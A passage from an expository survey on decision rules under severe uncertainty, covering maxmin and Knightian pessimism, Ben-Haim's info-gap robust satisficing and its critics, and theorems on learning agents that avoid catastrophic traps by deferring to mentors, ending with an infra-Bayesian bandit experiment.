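|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, volatility of 20% | 8% | 14.5% |
| Growth of 2%, volatility of 30% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Growth between −2% and 6%, volatility of 20% | 12% | 16.9% |

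In the first row, which involves no pessimism, option value makes the firm wait until profits are 81% above the break-even level. Higher volatility increases this margin to 126%. Knightian uncertainty reduces the margin to 41% but raises the break-even level by half, so the firm still builds later than in the first row.

The firm in the last row keeps the same range of growth rates however long it watches its profits, so it learns nothing about the growth rate from the extra delay. Its additional caution is therefore residual pessimism. To an observer, the delay looks the same as waiting to learn, so an agent's reluctance to commit isn't evidence that it is gathering useful information.

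Maxmin can also make an agent act sooner. Nishimura and Ozaki contrast the firm with a job seeker, who accepts a lower wage when Knightian uncertainty about future offers increases. Accepting a job ends the job seeker's uncertainty, whereas building a factory exposes the firm to it. *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011) shows more generally that such uncertainty can speed up a decision when it affects the payoff from continuing more than the payoff from stopping, and can delay it in the opposite case.

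### When waiting is itself irreversible

A maxmin agent may take an irreversible step that a Bayesian would decline. Suppose a logger offers a landowner 4 million for her forest today and won't return. If she keeps it, the forest will turn out to be worth either 10 million, perhaps because it contains a medicinal plant, or nothing. At even odds, keeping it has an expected value of 5 million, so a Bayesian keeps it. If the probability that it is worth 10 million could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected value of keeping it is 3 million, so a maxmin landowner lets the logger cut it down. If the logger would repeat the offer next year, after she has learned the forest's value, waiting would have an expected value of at least 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 million, and she would wait.

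In the original project, suppose the opportunity disappears during the year with probability ℓ. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − ℓ) − 1, and a Bayesian should act now if ℓ is above 0.6.

Delay can also destroy what the agent is trying to protect. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy involves two irreversible losses, because society can't recover money spent on controlling emissions or undo warming that happens while it waits. Gollier and colleagues report that in a model by Kolstad, where society can't scale back its pollution controls, the usual advice is reversed and the prospect of learning no longer justifies early precaution.

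Suppose a flood barrier costs 2 million and would prevent 10 million of damage if a suspected threat is real. A free one-year study will show whether it is, but a real threat will do 1 million of damage during that year. At even odds, building now costs 2 million and waiting costs ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5 million on average, so a Bayesian waits. If the chance of a real threat could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the average cost of waiting could be as high as 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 million, so a maxmin agent builds at once. Its pessimism makes it build before the free study is done because waiting is the dangerous option here.

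## Does aiming for "good enough" avoid the worst-case problem?

The maxmin agent's decision whether to investigate an irreversible project depended on how wide a range of probabilities it allowed. To use the maxmin rule, an agent has to know the limits of its uncertainty. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for people who have a best estimate and a result they need to achieve, but no idea how wrong the estimate might be.

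In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) warns that a worst-case analysis of everything the laws of science allow "may be uselessly over conservative". He proposes robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still give an acceptable result. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a result that is good enough.

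### How much error can an option withstand?

Suppose a farmer can plant one of two seeds. She estimates a profit, in thousands of dollars, of 10 from seed A, which is new, and 7 from seed B, which she knows well. Her estimate for A is less reliable. Let h, the horizon of error, measure how wrong the estimates might be. For each h, the set U(h) contains every case in which A's profit is within 4h of 10 and B's is within h of 7. At h = 0, the set contains only the estimates, and it grows as h increases. The farmer assigns no probabilities and sets no upper limit on h.

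The worst profit within a given horizon is 10 − 4h from A and 7 − h from B. If r is the result she needs and R(q, u) is the result of option q when the true values are u, the robustness of q is

$$\hat h(q,r) = \max\Big\{h \ge 0 : \min_{u\in U(h)} R(q,u) \ge r\Big\}$$

| Profit she needs | Largest error A withstands | Largest error B withstands | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2 | B |
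| 6 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 9 | 0.25 | Falls short even at h = 0 | A |

If she needs 5 to pay her debts, she should plant B, despite its lower estimate. If she needs 9, only A can provide it.

Ben-Haim's theory also has a measure of how easily an option could do better than expected, called opportuneness. It is the smallest error that would make a windfall w possible:

$$\hat\beta(q,w) = \min\Big\{h \ge 0 : \max_{u\in U(h)} R(q,u) \ge w\Big\}$$

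A smaller value is better. A profit of 12 requires an error of only 0.5 with A, but 5 with B. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options of similar robustness, so a farmer who needs exactly 6 would plant A. He also notes that giving up a little robustness can sometimes make a windfall much easier to achieve.

### What the requirement decides

A maxmin farmer has to fix h before she chooses. A has the better worst case when h is below 1, and B does when h is above 1. A robust satisficer fixes the requirement r instead, and switches from A to B when r falls below 6. For any requirement, the most robust option is also the maxmin choice at the largest error it withstands. For example, with r = 5, B withstands an error of 2, and at h = 2 the worst profits are 5 from B and 2 from A. The requirement therefore determines the satisficer's choice in the same way that the degree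 of pessimism determines the maxmin choice. If we see the farmer plant B, we can't tell whether she fears large errors or just has modest needs.

This is an advantage if the requirement is easier to state than the largest possible error. The farmer, for example, knows how much she owes. Ben-Haim mentions a regulator that limits a failure rate to one in a million per year, and a stockbroker who promises to maximise clients' wealth but only needs to beat other brokers.

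An agent that wants as much reward as possible has no such figure. Suppose it can take a safe reward of 0.4, or open a door that gives either 1 or 0 for ever. It estimates the chance of a good door at 0.5. If it requires 0.4, the safe option meets the requirement however wrong the estimate is, so the agent never opens the door. If it requires 0.41, the safe option falls short and the agent opens the door, even though its expected reward would also fall short if it had overestimated the chance by more than 0.09. Ben-Haim regards this dependence on needs as a strength, and for the farmer it is. But this agent's requirement has no obvious basis, and raising it by 0.01 is enough to make the agent take an irreversible gamble.

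### Is it the maxmin rule in another form?

In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) proves that info-gap theory's robustness model is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim, by contrast, has described info-gap theory as radically different from all other theories of decision under uncertainty. Sniedovich (2022) traces the dispute to a 2006 report.

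We can turn the proof into a game. The farmer picks a seed and a number h, then Murphy picks the worst profits within that horizon. The farmer scores h if her profit meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. With r = 5, her best choice is B with h = 2, because with h = 2.1 Murphy could push B's profit below 5 and her score would be 0. In general, the maxmin choice in this game is the most robust option, and its score is its robustness. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* also identifies the model with the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far conditions can move from a given point before a system fails.

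Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. A worst-case analysis determines how bad things could get, which requires a limit on the error. Info-gap theory determines how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, without needing such a limit. He adds that the two sometimes recommend different policies.

Sniedovich's proof is correct, but the score in its game is h, whereas an ordinary maxmin farmer cares about profit, so a maxmin farmer who fixes h = 0.5 can disagree with a robust satisficer who requires a profit of 5. But whatever profit the satisficer requires, a maxmin farmer would make the same choice at some value of h. Robust satisficing therefore still uses worst-case reasoning, and the required profit sets the amount of pessimism.

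### What about a catastrophe far from the estimate?

Sniedovich's other objection is more damaging. The method starts from the estimate and considers increasingly large errors until every option has failed. He proves that possibilities beyond that point have no effect on the answer, however many there are. But when uncertainty is severe, the estimate is probably poor and the truth may be far from it.

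Suppose a plant disease could strike B and cost the farmer 100, but only if the estimates are wrong by more than 3. The infra-Bayesian farmer gives a weight of 0.95 to a law that allows errors up to 2 and a weight of 0.05 to a law that allows errors up to 4. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Choice without the disease | Choice with the disease | Comparison with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
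| Robust satisficing, needs 5 | B | B | A withstands 1.25, B withstands 2 |
| Robust satisficing, can bear a loss of 10 | B | A | A withstands 5, B withstands 3 |
| Maxmin, errors up to 2 | B | B | Worst case is 2 for A, 5 for B |
| Maxmin, errors up to 4 | B | A | Worst case is −6 for A, −100 for B |
| Infra-Bayesian, two laws | B | A | Value is 1.6 for A, −0.25 for B |

The farmer who needs 5 ignores the disease. B fails to provide 5 at an error just above 2, and worse results at larger errors don't affect her choice, because she counts a profit of 4.9 as just as much of a failure as a loss of 100. The farmer who needs to avoid a loss of more than 10 does take the disease into account. Robust satisficing can therefore guard against a catastrophe if the requirement is to avoid that catastrophe, but a requirement set at a comfortable income can lead the farmer to ignore it.

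A farmer could protect herself by calculating robustness for many requirements. She would see that B never withstands an error above 3, however low the requirement. She would still have to weigh protection from ruin against a better chance of paying her debts.

A farmer who uses maxmin can also miss the disease if she rules out errors above 2. But she then has to say that such errors can't happen, and somebody can challenge that claim. The robust satisficer who needs 5 never has to consider whether they can happen.

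Ben-Haim has a reply to the charge that the method only checks options near the estimate. He says this depends on how large an error the option withstands. The farmer can be confident over a wide range only if the option withstands very large errors, and the analyst must judge whether it does. But an error of 2 counts as large if larger errors hardly ever happen, and knowing that is close to knowing the limit on error, which the farmer was supposed not to know.

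The ranking also depends on the estimate. If the farmer had estimated B's profit at 6 instead of 7, B would withstand an error of only 1, and A would be the more robust choice. So an error half as large as the one B is meant to withstand would change which seed she plants. In Sniedovich's example, an investor who needs a return of 10 divides money between two assets. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, it puts half in each and withstands nearly twice the error. Sniedovich asks why the investor should prefer one plan without a good reason to trust one pair of estimates over the other.

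He concludes that info-gap theory "cannot have it both ways", because if an estimate is good enough to build on, the uncertainty isn't severe. This goes too far, since B yields at least 5 if its estimate is off by no more than 2, however the farmer arrived at that estimate. The guarantee is useful to someone who trusts the estimate roughly but can't say exactly how far, though it is of little use to someone who doesn't trust it at all.

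### Are robust options more likely to succeed?

Ben-Haim's further defence is that the more robust option is often also more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In his simplest case, one option has a certain result. If that result meets the requirement, the option succeeds with probability 1. If it doesn't, the option is sure to fail, and the alternative can't be worse.

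The argument also works for the two seeds if a single cause affects both. Suppose a drought of severity h reduces A's profit to 10 − 4h and B's to 7 − h. With r = 5, B succeeds in droughts of severity up to 2, and A only up to 1.25. B is therefore at least as likely as A to succeed, whatever the probabilities of different droughts.

It fails if the causes are separate. If pests have a 10% chance of bringing A's profit below 5, and disease has a 30% chance of doing the same to B, then B is the worse bet, even if the robustness figures stay the same. Ben-Haim accepts that robustness doesn't always track the chance of success. To know whether it does in a particular case, the farmer needs to know how the errors arise.

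### The case for robust satisficing as a standard

Simon recommended satisficing because people can't calculate the best option in a complicated world. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, make a stronger claim. Under what they call radical uncertainty, the necessary probabilities aren't available, so even an agent with unlimited computing power should choose the option most likely to remain acceptable if its information is wrong. (They mean this in terms of how much error the option survives, without assigning probabilities.)

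Their main example is a student who loves field biology and has to choose a college. She can score each college on everything that matters to her, but she doesn't know which professors will leave or whether her interests will change. Suppose Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one. If one leaves, she can still study the subject at Brown but not at Swarthmore. They also describe a saver who wants a million dollars at retirement and looks for the plan that will provide it under the widest range of conditions. That plan may be quite different from the one with the highest expected return.

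Schwartz and colleagues distinguish this from preparing for the worst. The student wants a good college experience in as many situations as possible, rather than a bearable one in the worst case. They also say that satisficing is the right standard only when no amount of effort would give her the answer. If she could find it with enough time and trouble, satisficing would just be a practical shortcut.

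The claim that she needs no probabilities is less secure. If all three of Brown's biologists were about to retire and Swarthmore's had just arrived, having three biologists would no longer look safer than having one. Counting departures works only if she already assumes that departures are about equally likely at both colleges.

Schwartz and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei have since gone further, arguing that putting numbers on a decision leaves out too much. They make this case in their book *Choose Wisely*, which is introduced in Behavioral Scientist's *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*. Their objection would also apply to the farmer, who needs numbers for both her requirement and her errors.

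### Hidden probabilities and split votes

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine robust satisficing as a rule for choosing policies whose effects last for centuries. They focus on Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them.

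Their first worry is about the word "most". To say that one policy works in more futures than another, we need a way to measure the size of a set of futures. If every future counts equally, this measure behaves like a probability distribution, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad find a possible answer if the analysts instead compare policies across a set of probability distributions. A measure over these distributions need not be a probability, because they need not be rival candidates of which exactly one is true. This answer doesn't work for futures, because exactly one future will happen.

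Info-gap theory has a similar problem, even though it doesn't count futures. The farmer assumed that A's range grows four times as fast as B's. If it grew only twice as fast, A would withstand an error of 2.5 with r = 5 and would beat B. She can't choose this ratio without some view of how much more likely A's estimate is to be badly wrong than B's.

Their second question is why a robust policy should be good enough in most cases rather than the best in most cases. They answer by treating each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If we offer two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly, with 30% for each, and taxes alone win with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter supports every policy that is good enough, so supporters of the mix can vote for both versions.

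Aiming for "good enough" works only if the standard is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually defines it as low regret compared with the other policies available, so adding a policy can change which of the others count as acceptable. The health planner had the same trouble when adding treatment C made her switch from B to A. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that regret doesn't reflect how bad a catastrophe is if nobody could have avoided it. Info-gap theory has a clear advantage over minimax regret here because it already uses a fixed requirement, so adding a third seed wouldn't change how the farmer ranks seeds A and B.

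They do not endorse the rule. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but other voting methods might be better still, and many of those need no threshold.

### A study of climate policy

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a 2000 study by Robalino and Lempert, which compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The researchers simulated an economy of varied consumers and firms. They knew some quantities precisely, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million), but others only within a range, such as the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs, which they put between 0 and 0.1.

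There were too many combinations of values to test, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The researchers then varied the five quantities that mattered most, held the others at their averages, and measured each policy's regret. The combined policy could outperform taxes alone if people's preferences varied and if new technology either became cheaper with scale or gave its users a chance to learn about it. The researchers also mapped how the choice would depend on probabilities, and found that the combined policy was better when severe climate damage and an economy with these features were both at least moderately likely.

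This approach partly avoids Sniedovich's second objection, because it examines futures throughout the plausible range instead of moving outwards from one estimate. In a final step, analysts search the full range for cases where the recommended policy fails. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-term results of policies chosen with it. The case for it therefore rests mostly on whether the rule seems reasonable.

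### When experience can't correct the estimate

If an agent can learn safely, robust satisficing need not stop it from exploring, provided it requires slightly less than playing safe guarantees. Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds it can choose between a safe option worth 0.4 and an uncertain one. If it requires a total of 400, only playing safe every time guarantees this, so it never tries the uncertain option. If it requires 394, the stop-loss plan also guarantees enough, because it falls at most 5.4 short of 400. Opportuneness then favours the stop-loss plan, which can yield more than 400 if the uncertain option turns out to be better, while playing safe never can.

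The health planner has no such plan. Treatment A succeeds in 50% of cases, and B's success rate is 0.3 + 0.6m, where m is the unknown rate among patients with missing records. Suppose she estimates m at 0.75, the rate among the recorded patients. If she requires a success rate of 50%, she gives everyone A, as she would under the maxmin rule. If she requires 60%, she gives everyone B, which meets the requirement if m is at least 0.5. If she had estimated m at 0.4, neither treatment would reach 60% at that estimate, and she could not use the method to choose between them.

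Larger studies with the same gaps can't correct her estimate of m, so her requirement and her first guess will keep determining the choice, no matter how many patients she treats.

Ben-Haim cites evidence that robust strategies are common among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition eliminates those who bet badly. Unlike a foraging animal, which soon finds out whether it has eaten enough, the planner never finds out what happened to the missing patients, so nothing eliminates a bad estimate of their outcomes.

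## Can a trusted adviser replace dangerous experiments?

The health planner wouldn't have to guess about the missing patients if she could ask a doctor who had stayed in touch with them. Similarly, an agent facing two doors, one leading to lasting reward and the other to nothing, can't safely try either, but it can watch somebody who knows which is which. Several researchers have proved theorems about agents that can turn to an adviser, or "mentor", and learn from what the adviser does.

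An adviser can also make less of an agent's caution residual, because watching the adviser is an experience that may remove some of it.

### Assuming the worst among the plausible models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has a list of world models and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. At every step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan whose worst expected reward among the selected models is highest.

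Suppose a routine action is worth 0.5 under every model, and the value of a new action depends on the model.

| Model | Belief | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian values the new action at 0.77 and takes it. With β = 0.8, the agent considers models 1 and 2. The new action's worst case is 0.6, and the agent still takes it. With β = 0.95, the agent also considers model 3, the worst case falls to 0.3, and the agent keeps to the routine.

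The agent uses its beliefs only to decide which models go in the set. Once model 3 is in the set, its 7% probability matters as much as model 1's 70%. But the agent rebuilds the set at every step, so evidence against model 3 can remove it, whereas the plain maxmin agent's range never narrowed.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behavior at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were right. It hands over control if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, an agent with a worst-case value of 0.5 and a calculated mentor value of 0.9 hands over control with probability 0.2. The agent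 always hands over control if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over to the mentor tends to 0. Both results hold with probability 1 for any β between 0 and 1. They require that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. The theorems don't specify how long this takes. They also compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap still meets this standard, because the mentor could do no better from there.

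### How the pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events

A separate theorem deals with traps. It covers any event E that a program can detect within limits on time and memory that the designer sets in advance. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent, or even think of it. If μ is the true environment and w(μ) is its initial weight, then

$$\Pr[\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

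The mentor may still cause E. The constant c_E is the relative weight of a twin environment that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of punishment to show how a prior can lock an agent into a routine, but here it makes the agent safer. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true environment, so their relative weights don't change. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set, and any action that would cause E has a worst case of 0. The agent then either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

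The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true environment starts with a weight of 0.01 and its twin has a thousandth of that. With β = 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first so that the agent can learn more about the world. If this raised the true environment's weight to 0.5, β = 0.999995 would be enough for the same guarantee.

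Raising β doesn't make the agent copy its mentor exactly. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Heads isn't unprecedented, so pessimism doesn't stop the agent from choosing it more often than the mentor does.

### Could this be combined with infra-Bayesianism?

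In an online discussion, Kosoy pointed out to Cohen that their theories use the worst case for different purposes. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses it to avoid traps but assumes realizability, while infra-Bayesianism does not assume realizability and mostly does not address traps. Cohen agreed that his results assume realizability, but thought his agent's way of choosing actions resembled infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy said there might be a way to merge the two, since both use maxmin, but they did not settle the question.

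The safety proof depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is on the list. Under that assumption, the probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%. The proof then ties the twin's weight to the true environment's weight, which it can't do if the true environment isn't on the list.

In a very simple case, though, an infra-Bayesian agent can use an adviser. Suppose the agent that could open one door for a reward of either 1 or 0 forever, or decline for 0.4, now has an offer that doesn't expire. Under both of its laws, the adviser never opens a bad door. The first law has no other constraints. Under the second, which has weight w, the door is good and the adviser will soon open it if the agent hands over control. If handing over control lowers the agent's lifetime average by 0.01, doing so is worth 0.4 + 0.6w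 − 0.01, so the agent hands over control if w is above about 1.7%. Without the adviser, it would open the door only if w were above 40%. An agent with only the first law still has no reason to hand over control, because Murphy can make the door bad.

### An adviser who makes mistakes

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy proves a bound on ordinary regret, which includes the permanent loss from falling into a trap. The agent knows the reward in each state but not how actions change the state. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. In each round, it either acts or delegates to the adviser. When it delegates, it sees what the adviser did and what happened.

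The adviser must be "sane" in every state, meaning that it never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward still within reach, and that it takes a best long-term action with probability greater than some fixed ε. The adviser can otherwise be quite poor. For example, in a four-armed bandit, where nothing is irreversible, an adviser who picks arms at random is sane for any ε below one quarter.

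The agent uses posterior sampling, which on its own failed around traps because it sometimes acted on an unlikely hypothesis. Kosoy adds a check that lets the agent take an action itself only if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent discards a hypothesis when its probability becomes very low. A sane adviser takes only safe actions, so an action that passes the check is safe if the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis.

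Suppose the agent gets the one-door offer every round and thinks the door is equally likely to be good or bad. If it samples "good", it wants to open the door, but it delegates to the adviser because a sane adviser would never open a bad door. If the adviser opens the door, then the door must be good. If the adviser opens a good door with probability 0.2 each time, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. After 20 refusals, the agent's belief that the door is good has fallen from 50% to about 1%, without the agent ever opening the door itself.

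Kosoy proves that regret shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving the bound takes a lifetime 16 times as long. The number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the lifetime, so an agent that lives 10,000 times as long delegates about 10 times as many decisions in total. The agent's performance approaches the best possible even if the adviser takes the best action only 1% of the time.

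The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it guarantees nothing until the lifetime exceeds about a trillion rounds, even if we ignore the other factors. Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible, such as one that depends on the number of states and actions.

With Kosoy's "expanding safety envelope", in which safe actions reveal further safe ones, an agent might need an adviser only at the start, or not at all. At a frozen lake, the agent could stand on the shore, drill a hole a metre out, step forward if the ice is thick enough, and drill again. This works only if each safe step reveals something about the next. If no safe action gives any information about what is behind a door, the envelope never grows to include opening it.

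### Asking about unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice, and its list of hypotheses is unlikely to contain the truth. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace Bayesian beliefs with a measure of similarity. In each round, the agent sees an input x, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. Let μₜ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in round t. The agent never observes this probability, but the mentor's policy π satisfies

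$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Local generalization means that using the mentor's advice for a similar input x′ adds only a little risk. Two X-rays that show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would normally count as similar. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the description of the inputs would have to place these two X-rays far apart for local generalization to hold.

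The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own chance. Even a small risk in every round makes catastrophe almost certain over a long life, so keeping the average risk low isn't enough.

Local generalization isn't enough either. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. Suppose also that the inputs are divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own right action, and that a wrong action adds a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would never cause one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the regret of any agent that asks in a vanishing share of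 rounds tends to 1.

The sections cause trouble because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The guarantee becomes possible when the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn from examples in the absence of danger. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, which keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it asks for help when its intended action isn't one the mentor has taken in a similar situation. Total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help then tend to zero.

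The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change the state of the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never gets a reset, and may face infinitely many states. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's own total, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

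Plaut and colleagues build their proof on an improved method for avoiding catastrophe. If a single number describes each situation and the agent has a million rounds, it makes roughly 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of about 0.001, for a total of about 0.03 (ignoring constants and logarithms, with L = 1). Since the agent never sees the risks, this guarantee holds for every set of risks that satisfies local generalization. They can therefore link avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward by letting the "risks" stand for the agent's chances of moving into different states from those the mentor would have reached.

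The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting share of rounds in which the agent asks a question, again ignoring constants.

| Rounds | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 3% | 18% | 53% |
| A trillion | 0.1% | 3% | 28% |

The agent does become self-sufficient, but when ten numbers describe each situation, it still asks the adviser for help more than a quarter of the time after a trillion rounds. Describing a scan takes far more than ten numbers, so the result mainly shows that self-sufficiency is possible, unless somebody finds a much shorter description that preserves the relevant similarities.

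### Caution without a worst-case rule

A more recent agent avoids untested actions without using maxmin. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use an ordinary Bayesian agent but confine its real rewards to the top of the range it considers possible, so it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Suppose real rewards lie between 0.99 and 1, while the agent's models allow anything from 0 to 1. An agent that expects 0.995 will refuse a plan with more than a 0.5% chance of giving 0 forever, even if the plan would otherwise give a perfect reward.

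The agent hands over to a mentor if the value it expects falls to 0.98 or less. It also hands over at random, less and less often but for longer and longer periods, to learn strategies it wouldn't try itself. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least nearly as well as its best mentor in all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T rounds, ignoring constants. As in Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the comparison is with how the mentor would do from the agent's current situation. Under the schedule used in the proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be in charge about 70% of the time around the millionth round and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

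The safety guarantee is also stronger than Cohen and Hutter's. If the range is wide enough, the agent's own policy is certain never to be the first to trigger a given event, whereas the earlier theorem gave only a high probability that depended on the weight of the true environment. The new safety proof doesn't require the true environment to be among the agent's models, although the result about matching the best mentor does. But the agent is uncomputable, and each extra bit in the shortest program that detects the event halves the band within which the designer must keep the real rewards.

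### What the adviser doesn't know

An adviser's refusal is informative only if the adviser knows something about the door. Suppose the adviser in the 20-refusals example has never seen such a door and refuses out of caution. The agent would still become 99% sure that the door is bad, although nobody has any evidence about it. This adviser isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, because it would never open the door even if the door were good, but the agent can't detect this from the refusals.

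Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no adviser and can only abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. Its average regret can tend to zero if its inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, but not if every input is far from the familiar ones, because the agent then has no safe way to explore.

An adviser may also be unable to see the consequences. If a doctor has always given patients treatment A and knows nothing about the missing patients on B, the planner can't learn which treatment is better by copying the doctor. An adviser who can't see the coin doesn't help in the guessing game in the dark either, and an agent can match this adviser perfectly and still lose half the reward it could have had.

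For some dangers, the adviser doesn't need to understand the consequences. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but might still be very unlikely to take it by chance because it is so complicated. This is a good argument about elaborate accidents, but it doesn't cover harmful habits. If the mentor is a gardener who regularly sprays a pesticide that slowly poisons a well, spraying has a precedent, so the guarantee against unprecedented events doesn't stop the agent from spraying too.

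A bad adviser can also make a regret guarantee worthless. If the adviser has a one in 20,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent that is certain to cause one has almost no regret relative to the adviser. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have an adviser who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to build the application.

An agent can sometimes do better than its adviser. Kosoy's agent does so by recognising and repeating the adviser's best actions. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would outperform a human mentor because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. But an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has may be unprecedented, and the Golden Handcuffs agent would then avoid it even if it were harmless. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous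 mentors could help, if somebody can establish that they are safe. Without a way to establish this in advance, the mentors would carry out the dangerous experiments instead of the agent.

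## Is the remaining caution a cost or a protection?

Advisers can make an agent less cautious, but an agent that follows the maxmin rule still assumes the worst about anything that neither it nor its adviser can find out. This prevents disasters if the worst often happens, but wastes reward if it rarely does. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* measured both effects in one experiment.

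### A bandit with a trap

The agent pulls one of two arms in each round. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. In a safe world these are the only possible outcomes, but in a risky world each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of subtracting 1,000 from the agent's reward.

The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. Once it can tell the arms apart, it avoids the better one because its worst-case reward is lower. The experimenters compared it with a Bayesian agent that assigns a probability to the world being risky and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward.

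| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Regret here is the shortfall relative to an agent that knows which world it is in. It includes the expected loss from each pull, whether or not a catastrophe happens.

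When almost all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, while a Bayesian with the wrong prior typically keeps pulling the dangerous arm until the first catastrophe. When almost all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the better arm once and then avoids it, giving up nearly all the extra reward.

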